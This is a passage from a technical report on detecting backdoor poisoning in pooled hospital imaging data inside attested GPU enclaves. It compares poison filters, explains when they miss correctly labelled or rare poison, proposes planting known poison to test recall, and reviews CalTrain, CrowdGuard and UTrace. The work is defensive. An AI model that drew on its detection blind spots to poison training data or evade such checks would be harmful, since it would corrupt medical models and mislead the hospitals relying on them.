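Both filters compare each example with the rest of its class, so they remove a disproportionate share of an honest hospital's scans even when its scanner makes them only moderately different from the others.

Suppose one hospital supplies 5% of a class, and its scanner shifts the activations by two standard deviations, which still leaves heavy overlap with the other hospitals' scans. If the top direction follows this shift and the activations are normally distributed, a filter that deletes 7.5% of the class would remove about 48% of that hospital's scans and 5% of the others'.

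Uneven classes also make real poison harder to find. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) shrank nine of the ten classes in public datasets and relabelled poisoned images from the small classes as the large one. Someone who labelled cancer scans as healthy would create the same pattern. The table shows how activation clustering performed on handwritten digits.

| Largest class compared with smallest | Recall | False-positive rate |
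|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 61.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 times | 57.2% | 8.9% |
| 100 times | 31.5% | 0.8% |
| 200 times | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the spectral filter's average recall over ten attacks was 43% when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 24% when it was 100 times the size. For activation clustering, the average fell from 37% to 15%. Lin and colleagues also found that the same number of poisoned images made a stronger backdoor when class sizes were more uneven.

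They blame the large classes for distorting the statistics that such filters rely on. The small share of poison may also explain part of the drop for the digits. At a ratio of 200, the nine small classes hold a total of roughly 270 images, so the poison can make up at most about 4% of the target class, and k-means has trouble splitting off such a small group.

When Li and colleagues combined poison-free data from several sources, the share that TraceGuard deleted rose from 5–10% to 20%. They warn that a filter can change the make-up of a dataset by deleting more from some sources than others, and that a deletion does not prove that a contributor meant harm. Adding a fairness method afterwards may not repair the damage. In *FR-Train*'s (2020) experiments, combining data cleaning with methods for fairer training sometimes reduced both accuracy and fairness.

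### Rules that can delete nothing

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) states that an ideal detector would flag nothing in a dataset without poison. The original spectral filter cannot do this. A program can come closer by first deciding whether a class looks suspicious, and only then choosing which examples to delete.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for a shift in activations shared by many members of a class. It deletes from a class only if that shift is unusually strong compared with the shifts in the other classes. The filter deleted nothing from three unpoisoned datasets. On poisoned data, removing this check left recall unchanged but raised the average false-positive rate from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%.

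The class check assumes that the attacker targets a single class, and it needs several classes to compare. The rule divides each class's distance from the median by the median of those distances. With two classes, such as "normal" and "pneumonia", both lie equally far from the median, so the result is always 1 or −1. The threshold is 10, so the filter would never delete anything.

A simple check for the spectral filter would be to compare a class's two largest singular values, because a distinct group of poisoned examples raises the first one most. Tran and colleagues published these values for two classes. The ratio of the first to the second was 1.07 for clean birds and 1.14 for clean cats, and it rose to 1.34 and 1.83 after they added poison. A threshold of 1.2 would separate these four cases, but four are too few to trust it. Very rare poison would hardly change the ratio, and a distinct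 group of clean examples would also raise it.

Activation clustering can already leave a class unfiltered, and its silhouette rule works better if each class has its own threshold. Nine of the ten classes that Chen and colleagues tested had higher silhouette scores when poisoned than when clean, so comparing each class with its own clean score could catch one more poisoned class than the best fixed threshold did. But the difference was only 0.02 for two of those nine, and random variation between training runs might hide it.

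### Comparing contributors

The enclave can compare what share of each hospital's data the filter flags. If each of twelve similar hospitals supplies 1,000 scans of a class and the filter flags 7.5% overall, each should have about 75 flagged scans. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 100.

A hospital's high count could come from poison or an unusual scanner, and comparing its counts across diagnoses can help distinguish the two. An unusual scanner should raise the count in every diagnosis, while poison with one target class should raise it mainly in that class. If the count is high in every diagnosis, the program can filter the hospital's data separately. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a specialist clinic could have a high count in a single diagnosis without any poison, and an attacker could spread poison over several.

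Staff at the hospital that sent a flagged scan can look at it without breaching confidentiality. The enclave could send each hospital a list of its own flagged scans, encrypted so that only that hospital can read it. An honest radiologist could then correct a wrong label or explain that the scans show a rare disease. But the person who answers might be the insider who planted the poison, so the hospital's word alone should not be enough to restore a scan. The insider would also learn from the list which poisoned scans the filter had caught.

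### What a small clean set adds

With a clean set, the hospitals no longer have to guess how much of the data is poisoned. SCR uses 30 clean examples per class. It approximates each suspect example's activations as a blend of the activations of clean examples from the same class. The part that the blend doesn't reproduce is then checked for a pattern shared across suspect examples.

Yang and colleagues tested this on three image datasets with up to twelve attacks each. Average recall was above 99.5% on every dataset, and the average false-positive rate was below 2%. They gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, but no clean set. It caught an average of 86%, 66% and 66% of the poison on the three datasets. Thirty clean examples per class can therefore help more than knowing ε exactly, at least for attacks on a single class.

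Much smaller clean sets cause problems. SCR sets its threshold a number of standard deviations above the average clean score, and that number rises when there are few clean examples, to allow for uncertainty. It works out to 2.5 with 30 examples, 4.1 with five and 8.0 with three, which would let a lot of poison through. The detector in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) needs only one clean example per class, but it caught only 43% to 71% of the poison on average in the SCR tests, where it had 30.

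A clean set can also put a limit on false positives, though the limit may not hold in practice. Lin and colleagues propose a filter that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's prediction changes, because predictions for poisoned images tend to change less. It flags an image if the change is no larger than the sixth-smallest change among 100 clean images. They prove that this should flag at most about 6% of clean data, but in their CIFAR-10 tests the rate ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%.

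An unlucky choice of clean images could raise the calculated rate to about 11%, but is very unlikely to raise it to 30%. One possible reason for a rate that high is that the model had trained on the suspect images but not on the clean ones, and a model's predictions are usually steadier on images it has seen. The hospitals can reduce this problem by including the clean set in the preliminary model's training data.

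A similar mismatch would affect a spectral filter that set its threshold using clean examples. The filter computes the top direction from the suspect data, so suspect examples tend to score higher along it than clean examples that weren't used to compute it. Yang and colleagues attribute their high false-positive rates without the class check to this mismatch. A clean set therefore works best with such a check.

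Nobody is allowed to search the pooled scans for clean examples, so the hospitals have to get them elsewhere. Public scans are easy to inspect but may come from different scanners and patients. Qi's group suggests collecting new data or using a trusted source, and cites work on extracting a clean subset automatically from poisoned data.

The hospitals could also build the set themselves. If each of twelve hospitals had its own radiologists check three scans per diagnosis, the set would contain 36 examples per class. A malicious hospital could put triggered scans among its three, so the program should judge each hospital's data using only the 33 examples from the others. But the filter would then flag more scans from a hospital with an unusual scanner, because the other hospitals' examples would include nothing similar.

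### Planting known poison

The enclave can measure recall if it creates some of the poison itself. No published test of this kind appears to exist for blind filtering, so the procedure below is a proposal.

1. Before attestation, the hospitals agree on several triggers, target classes and amounts of poison, and on the recall the filter must reach.
2. Inside the enclave, the program copies the pooled data. It picks scans at random, adds a trigger, changes their labels and records which ones it altered.
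3. It trains a preliminary model on the copy and runs the filter with the settings intended for the real data.
4. It adds the trigger to scans held back from training and measures how often the planted backdoor works.
5. It counts how many planted scans the filter removed and how many other scans it removed from each class and contributor.
6. It deletes the copy and releases only the totals.
7. If the filter passes, the program runs it on the original data.

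Step 4 distinguishes a filter failure from a backdoor the model never learned. The number of other scans counted in step 5 is an upper limit on false positives, since some of those scans may be real poison.

This test improves on a rehearsal on public data because it plants the poison among the hospitals' own scans. It can also help choose ε. The hospitals could agree on a list of candidate values and have the program pick the lowest one that reaches 95% recall on the planted scans. They would fix this rule before attestation, and the program would choose the value afterward.

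One training run is not enough to test the filter, because a filter often catches nearly all the poison in one run and none in the next. Removing all 250 planted scans in one run therefore doesn't establish that recall is at least 98.8%, since that figure assumes each scan is an independent test. A filter that fails in a third of its runs would still pass three in a row 30% of the time, but eight in a row only 4% of the time. At the prices assumed earlier, eight extra training runs would cost about $590 for the ImageNet-size job and less than $10 for the CIFAR-size one.

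Two earlier ideas resemble the planted test. Confusion training, by Qi and colleagues, also adds known mislabelled images to a suspect dataset, but it does so to expose the attacker's poison rather than to measure recall. *Pick your Poison* defines a game in which a researcher trains one model on poisoned data and another on clean data, picks one by coin toss, and has a detector classify it as poisoned or clean. The researcher knows the right answer, as in the planted test, but the game tests detectors that examine a finished model without its training data.

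Catching planted poison is weak evidence that a filter will catch other kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, both filters would have passed a test with only a planted patch, although they missed nearly all of the Adap-Patch poison. The hospitals should therefore plant several kinds of poison, including correctly labelled scans and faint triggers, in amounts as small as those they fear. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a filter that misses an obvious patch is unlikely to catch a careful attacker's poison.

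### Signs of failure in the totals

The program can release totals for each class and contributor, leaving out any small enough to expose patients' information. Released totals can also help an attacker, so the hospitals should agree beforehand on which ones to release. The program also needs to include the responses below, or the hospitals will have to agree on new code and start a new run.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
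|---|---|---|
| The planted backdoor rarely works | Too little training, or too little planted poison | Train for longer or plant more before judging the filter |
| The planted backdoor works, but recall is low | Unsuitable layer or threshold, or poison too rare for the filter | Try other layers, whitening or a filter that uses a clean set |
| The filter flags nothing in the real data | No poison, or a kind the filter cannot find | Check recall on similar planted poison before trusting the result |
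| Deletions reach the cap in many small classes | ε is a fixed count and too high for them | Set ε as a share of each class |
| The smaller cluster holds 30% or more in most classes | K-means is splitting clean classes | Delete nothing without a reclassification check |
| One class loses far more data than the rest | Poison, or a genuine subtype | Run reclassification on that class and count the contributors involved |
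| One hospital has a high flagged share in every class | Different scanner or patients | Filter its data separately |
| One hospital has a high flagged share in one class | Poison, or a specialist clinic | Leave those scans out and ask the hospital to check them |
| Different random seeds flag different examples | The filter is splitting ordinary variation | Delete only what most runs flag |
| Accuracy on one diagnosis falls after filtering | The filter deleted genuine examples, or the class is now too small | Compare with a model trained without filtering, and do not release either until the cause is clear |

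## Proving which filter ran: attestation and earlier enclave systems

Once the hospitals have agreed on a filter and its thresholds, each needs evidence that the enclave ran that program with those settings on the data they sent. Attestation provides part of this evidence, and the program has to provide the rest by recording what it read and produced.

### From a fused key to a signed report

In their security study of the H100, Gu and colleagues worked out how the GPU proves its identity. NVIDIA burns a private key into each card, and only the GPU's security hardware can read it. At startup, the GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and hashes of its firmware, so altered firmware should produce a different key. The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key. The burned-in key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which links the two.

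A verifier program inside the confidential VM then makes these checks:

1. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the individual card. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up through the GPU model to NVIDIA's root authority.
2. It swaps the root certificate for its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and checks every signature in the chain.
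3. It asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests the GPU's report and checks the signature. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to accept work. Steps 3 and 5 need NVIDIA's servers, so an outage there could delay the job.

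The CPU issues the VM's own report. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes the checks for a cluster of confidential VMs. The CPU hashes the VM's firmware, kernel and initial files before the operating system starts, and signs the result. The verifier sends a fresh random number that the report must include, which stops the host from replaying an old report. The verifier also checks that the signing key traces back to Intel or AMD, that the hash matches the agreed value, and that the CPU's own firmware is recent enough. The hospitals need to verify both reports together, as Asad and Grunseid describe.

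Physical attacks published in 2025 showed that someone with access to the running machine can defeat current enclaves. A valid report is therefore convincing only if the hospitals also trust whoever houses the hardware.

### Getting the filter into the measurement

The GPU's report covers its firmware and mode, so it would look the same whether the card was running the agreed filter, a broken one or none at all. The VM's measurement therefore has to cover the filter's code.

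It may not do so by default. Developers usually package a program as a container image, which the VM downloads after it has started. By then the CPU has finished measuring. *C8s* offers three ways to close this gap:

- **A fixed list.** The measured files include the hashes of the only images the VM may run.
- **A signing key.** The measured files include a customer's public key, and the VM runs any image that the customer has signed.
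- **An encrypted image.** A key server releases the decryption key only to a VM that passes attestation.

The fixed list suits the hospitals best. With a signing key, whoever holds the private key could authorise a new image with a looser threshold, and the VM's measurement would stay the same. Encryption keeps the image secret but doesn't prove to anyone else which image is running. Asad and colleagues note that a fixed list means rebuilding the measured files for every change, but the hospitals want a change to require new agreement anyway.

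The hospitals also have to know which source code the approved hash corresponds to. If the same code always produces an identical image, each hospital can build the image itself and compare hashes. Otherwise, they have to trust whoever built the approved image.

The measurement should include the libraries too, since implementations of the same filter can have very different defaults. For training in Intel SGX, an older kind of enclave that protects a single program, *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) measured the Python scripts, the PyTorch library and every other file the enclave used. Its program also hashed each input file while reading it into memory, so the host could not swap the file between the check and its use.

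### What the signed result has to include

*Laminator* produces a signed statement containing hashes of the trained model, its architecture and its training data, which ties the three together. A filtering job needs a longer statement, and the list below is a proposed extension.

| Item in the signed record | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the filter code and libraries | Someone runs a different filter |
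| Thresholds, layer and other settings | The right filter runs with a limit so low that it deletes almost nothing |
| Random seed | Someone repeats the job until the filter happens to miss the poison |
| A hash of each hospital's data | The host leaves out one hospital's scans or supplies an old version |
| Hashes of the final model and the released totals | Someone attaches a genuine record to a different model |
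| GPU model and driver version | A later check runs on different hardware and gets a different answer |

The program can create a signing key when it starts and put the public half in the VM's attestation report. It then signs the record with the private half, which never leaves the enclave.

The same filter can catch nearly all the poison in one run and none in the next, depending on the seed, so no single party should choose the seed. Each hospital could send a secret random number along with its decryption key, and the program could hash the numbers together to make the seed. One honest hospital is enough to make the result unpredictable. The host can still force a restart by shutting the machine down, in which case the hospitals should send the same numbers again.

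A hash could reveal a short piece of data, such as a brief clinical note, because an outsider could hash many likely versions and look for a match. Each hospital can prevent this by adding a secret random value to its data before hashing. It can then look for its own hash in the signed record to confirm that the enclave used its data unaltered.

Hashing and signing add little time. In Duddu and colleagues' tests, which used only CPUs, they lengthened training by at most 0.32%, and signing took 15 to 31 milliseconds. Hashing took 1.1 seconds for 100 MB of face images and 0.1 seconds for 50 MB of film reviews. At those speeds, hashing the 193 GB of images in the ImageNet-size job would take between 6 and 36 minutes, or at most about 2% of the 30-hour total.

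Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a computation was correct, are much slower. Duddu and colleagues cite one for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network, that took 72 seconds for a single pass through 262,144 records.

The signature confirms only which code ran. *Laminator* notes that attesting a privacy method shows that someone used it, but not that the code implements it correctly.

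### How long attestation and start-up take

Attestation takes seconds. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attempts for an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H200. The verifier and Intel's supporting services ran on the same host, which avoided network delays. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports 8.3 seconds to attest an AMD machine and its GPU through a verification service over HTTPS, plus 15.6 seconds to attest the AI model loaded on it.

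The same paper measured a start-up time of about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine, and the published speed ratios imply about 18 seconds for a confidential one. Asad and colleagues put the time for a cloud provider to supply a new confidential VM at tens of seconds. Even if all twelve hospitals verify the machine one after another, the whole process should take a few minutes, which is negligible beside an ImageNet-size job but noticeable beside the 13-minute CIFAR-size one.

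### Why a second run may give a different answer

A hospital that doubts the hardware might ask for a second run elsewhere and compare the hashes of the two results. The hashes match only if the results are identical bit for bit, and repeating a GPU training run often doesn't reproduce every bit.

The reason is rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can change. Training repeats such sums many times, so small differences can grow. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes the effect on deep learning as sometimes extreme.

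PyTorch has settings that force a fixed order, and the hospitals should turn them on and test them in the rehearsal. The settings work only within one type of GPU. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the same training on an H100 and an older V100 can produce models with similar accuracy but very different predictions. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism (a run repeats on its own hardware) from reproducibility (a run gives the same bits on any hardware).

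Researchers have found two ways to get exact agreement across machines. *Verde* (2025) presents a library that rewrites common operations so that every GPU does the arithmetic in the same order. *Hawkeye* (2026) leaves the GPU program unchanged and, given the type of GPU, simulates its matrix multiplication afterwards on a CPU. The simulation reproduced the GPU's result exactly in every test, including those with 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

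For the spectral-signature filter, rounding mostly affects examples near the cut-off. Two scans with almost equal scores may swap ranks, which changes the hash but hardly affects the outcome. Activation clustering is more fragile, since a slightly different starting point can lead k-means to another split and change whether a whole class is flagged as poisoned.

A practical check would treat training and filtering separately. The program could save the activations and score them on a CPU in a fixed order, so that an auditor can repeat the filter's decisions exactly. For training, the auditor could rerun a sample of steps instead of the whole run, as the tool released with *OPEN-1B* allows for any step of that model's training. If the auditor does repeat the whole run, the hospitals should agree beforehand on how much the two lists of flagged scans may differ, then compare them. These checks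 use the scans or information derived from them, so they must also run in an enclave.

### Keeping the preliminary model inside

The preliminary model should never leave the enclave unless the hospitals' rules allow it to become the final one. The program trained it on unfiltered data, so it contains any backdoor the poisoned data created. It may also reveal information about the scans.

In the CalTrain paper, Gu and colleagues discuss two ways to extract information about training data from a model. In model inversion, an attacker tries to rebuild an input from the model's confidence scores. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training set. Gu and colleagues thought membership inference would not apply to their system, because the attacker must already have the record and contributors can't see one another's data. That argument is weaker for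 hospitals, since patients move between them and take their scans along.

For protection, they suggest differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. This may suit the final model, but in the preliminary run it could also weaken the backdoor that the filter needs to detect.

The simplest safeguard is to keep the preliminary model in memory and delete it once the filter has finished. The CPU encrypts each confidential VM's memory with a temporary key, and a GPU reset deletes the session keys and wipes the card's memory. If the hospitals want to allow later audits, the program can instead seal the model by encrypting it with a key that only the same attested program can obtain. The hospitals should set a date for destroying that key. They should also delete or seal the saved activations and scores in the same way.

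The enclave should release only the final model, the signed record and the agreed totals. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), a system for tracing poison to its source, publishes scores only for whole contributors, because scores for single examples could help with membership inference. Comparing totals across runs can also leak information. If two runs differ only in one patient's scans, the change in the number flagged may reveal whether the filter flagged those scans. The hospitals should therefore limit the number of runs as well as what each run releases.

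### CalTrain: tracing a fault back to its source

CalTrain, which Gu and colleagues built at IBM in 2018, is the nearest precedent for what the hospitals want to do. It computes activations for pooled private data inside an enclave and uses them to find poison. But it looks for poison after someone notices a wrong prediction, whereas the hospitals want to remove it before training the final model.

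Each contributor encrypts its examples with its own key and gives that key to the enclave. The enclave decrypts the examples, checks where they came from and shuffles them together for training. Contributors send the labels unencrypted, which hospitals could not accept if the labels were diagnoses.

The researchers split the network in two to fit SGX's 128 MB limit. The first layers ran inside the enclave with the training data and the rest ran outside, so the early layers' outputs left the enclave in readable form. To find a safe place for the split, the researchers turned each layer's outputs into images and checked whether a second network could still recognise their contents. In an 18-layer network, it could do so for the first three layers, so they recommended keeping four inside. The contributors could repeat this test after every epoch and move the split. An H100 can hold the whole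 network, so it doesn't need to be split this way.

Training took 6% longer with two convolutional layers in the enclave, 22% longer with all ten, and about 8% longer with the recommended cut. Gu and colleagues suspect that a compiler option for faster arithmetic had no effect inside the enclave. The test machine was an ordinary Intel i7 with no GPU listed, so these figures can't be used to estimate overheads on an H100. The two networks they tested reached about 77% and 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, both with and without protection.

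After training, a second enclave runs every example through the finished model and stores a record with four parts:

- the fingerprint, which is the example's activations in the layer just before the output, scaled to a standard length
- the class label
- the contributor
- a hash of the original example

When a user reports a wrong prediction, CalTrain computes the fingerprint of that input and looks for the closest fingerprints under the same label. Investigators then ask the contributors for those few examples and use the hashes to confirm that none were substituted. A malicious contributor could refuse, but the record would still show whose data it was.

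Gu and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it label any photograph containing the trigger as one particular actor. For a triggered photograph of the director Ridley Scott, the nine closest training examples were all poisoned. For a triggered photograph of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine included poisoned examples and three ordinary labelling errors, which were pictures of women labelled as the actor. The researchers think the poisoned examples and the labelling errors both contributed to the misclassification.

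This task was easier than filtering because the search started from an input that contained the trigger. The paper describes three searches but gives no recall or false-positive rate. Because of Intel's licensing rules, the prototype skipped attestation and ran as if it had succeeded.

Another weakness is that the fingerprints are safe only while their holder lacks the complete model. Contributors receive the model and the server's operator can get the fingerprints, so a hospital that colluded with the operator could try to reconstruct other hospitals' scans. Sealing the records inside a GPU enclave would reduce this risk. The hospitals could then keep CalTrain's four-part records as a backup in case someone later notices a backdoor that survived the filter.

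### CrowdGuard: inspecting hidden layers in enclaves

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) inspects activations inside enclaves to catch poisoned models, rather than poisoned examples, before they do any damage. It is designed for federated learning, where a server averages the participants' models.

Before averaging, the server sends all the new models to enclaves on the participants' machines. Each enclave runs the local data through every model and measures how far each hidden layer's outputs have moved from those of the previous shared model. It then applies statistical tests to see whether some models stand out. If they do, it splits the models into two clusters, discards the smaller one and tests again. If none stand out, it discards nothing, whereas the spectral-signature filter deletes a fixed quota.

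The enclaves stop participants from copying one another's models, but a malicious participant can still produce a false vote by feeding its own enclave false data. The server therefore also clusters the votes and follows the majority, which works only if fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the system correctly classified every model as poisoned or clean in almost all tests, even when 49 of 100 participants were malicious. The exception was the first round of training from random weights, when it accepted all the models. The backdoor had no effect in that round, and the system caught the poisoned models from the next round on.

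Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds in an SGX enclave, 18.1 seconds on the same CPU without one, and 12.8 seconds with an unprotected GPU. This is a rare measurement of hidden-layer inspection inside an enclave, and the 63% increase over the unprotected CPU is modest. The timings don't apply directly to the hospitals' filter, which runs on a GPU and has to pick out single scans. The detection rates don't either, because a whole model trained on poisoned data gives more evidence than one poisoned scan.

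### UTrace: tracing without trusted hardware

UTrace serves the same purpose as CalTrain but replaces the enclave with a cryptographic method called secure multi-party computation. Several servers each hold a share of the data that looks meaningless on its own, and they compute on the shares together. Nobody has to trust a chip maker, but the contributors have to trust that most of the servers are not colluding against them.

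During training, the servers save a compressed gradient for each example. When someone reports a wrong prediction, the servers compare its gradient with the saved ones. Each contributor's score is the average similarity of its best-matching examples, typically 32, so that a large amount of clean data can't hide a little poison.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on CIFAR-10 with ten contributors. They set the threshold so that it should wrongly flag about 0.1% of honest contributors. The table gives the share of malicious contributors that UTrace caught.

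| Attack | Kind of poison | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Trigger and false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation | False labels on a subgroup | 72% | 24% |
| Witches' Brew | Correct labels | 50% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | Correct labels | 35% | 0.2% |

Correctly labelled poison was the hardest to find, as it was with the activation filters. UTrace still tended to rank the malicious contributors near the top in those tests, so investigators could use the scores to decide where to look first, even when the scores don't justify an accusation.

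The main drawback is time. Preparing the gradients for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours without protection against servers that break the protocol, and 1,372 hours with it. After that, each trace took less than four minutes on a fast local network. In a GPU enclave, collecting the activations for a dataset of that size should take seconds.
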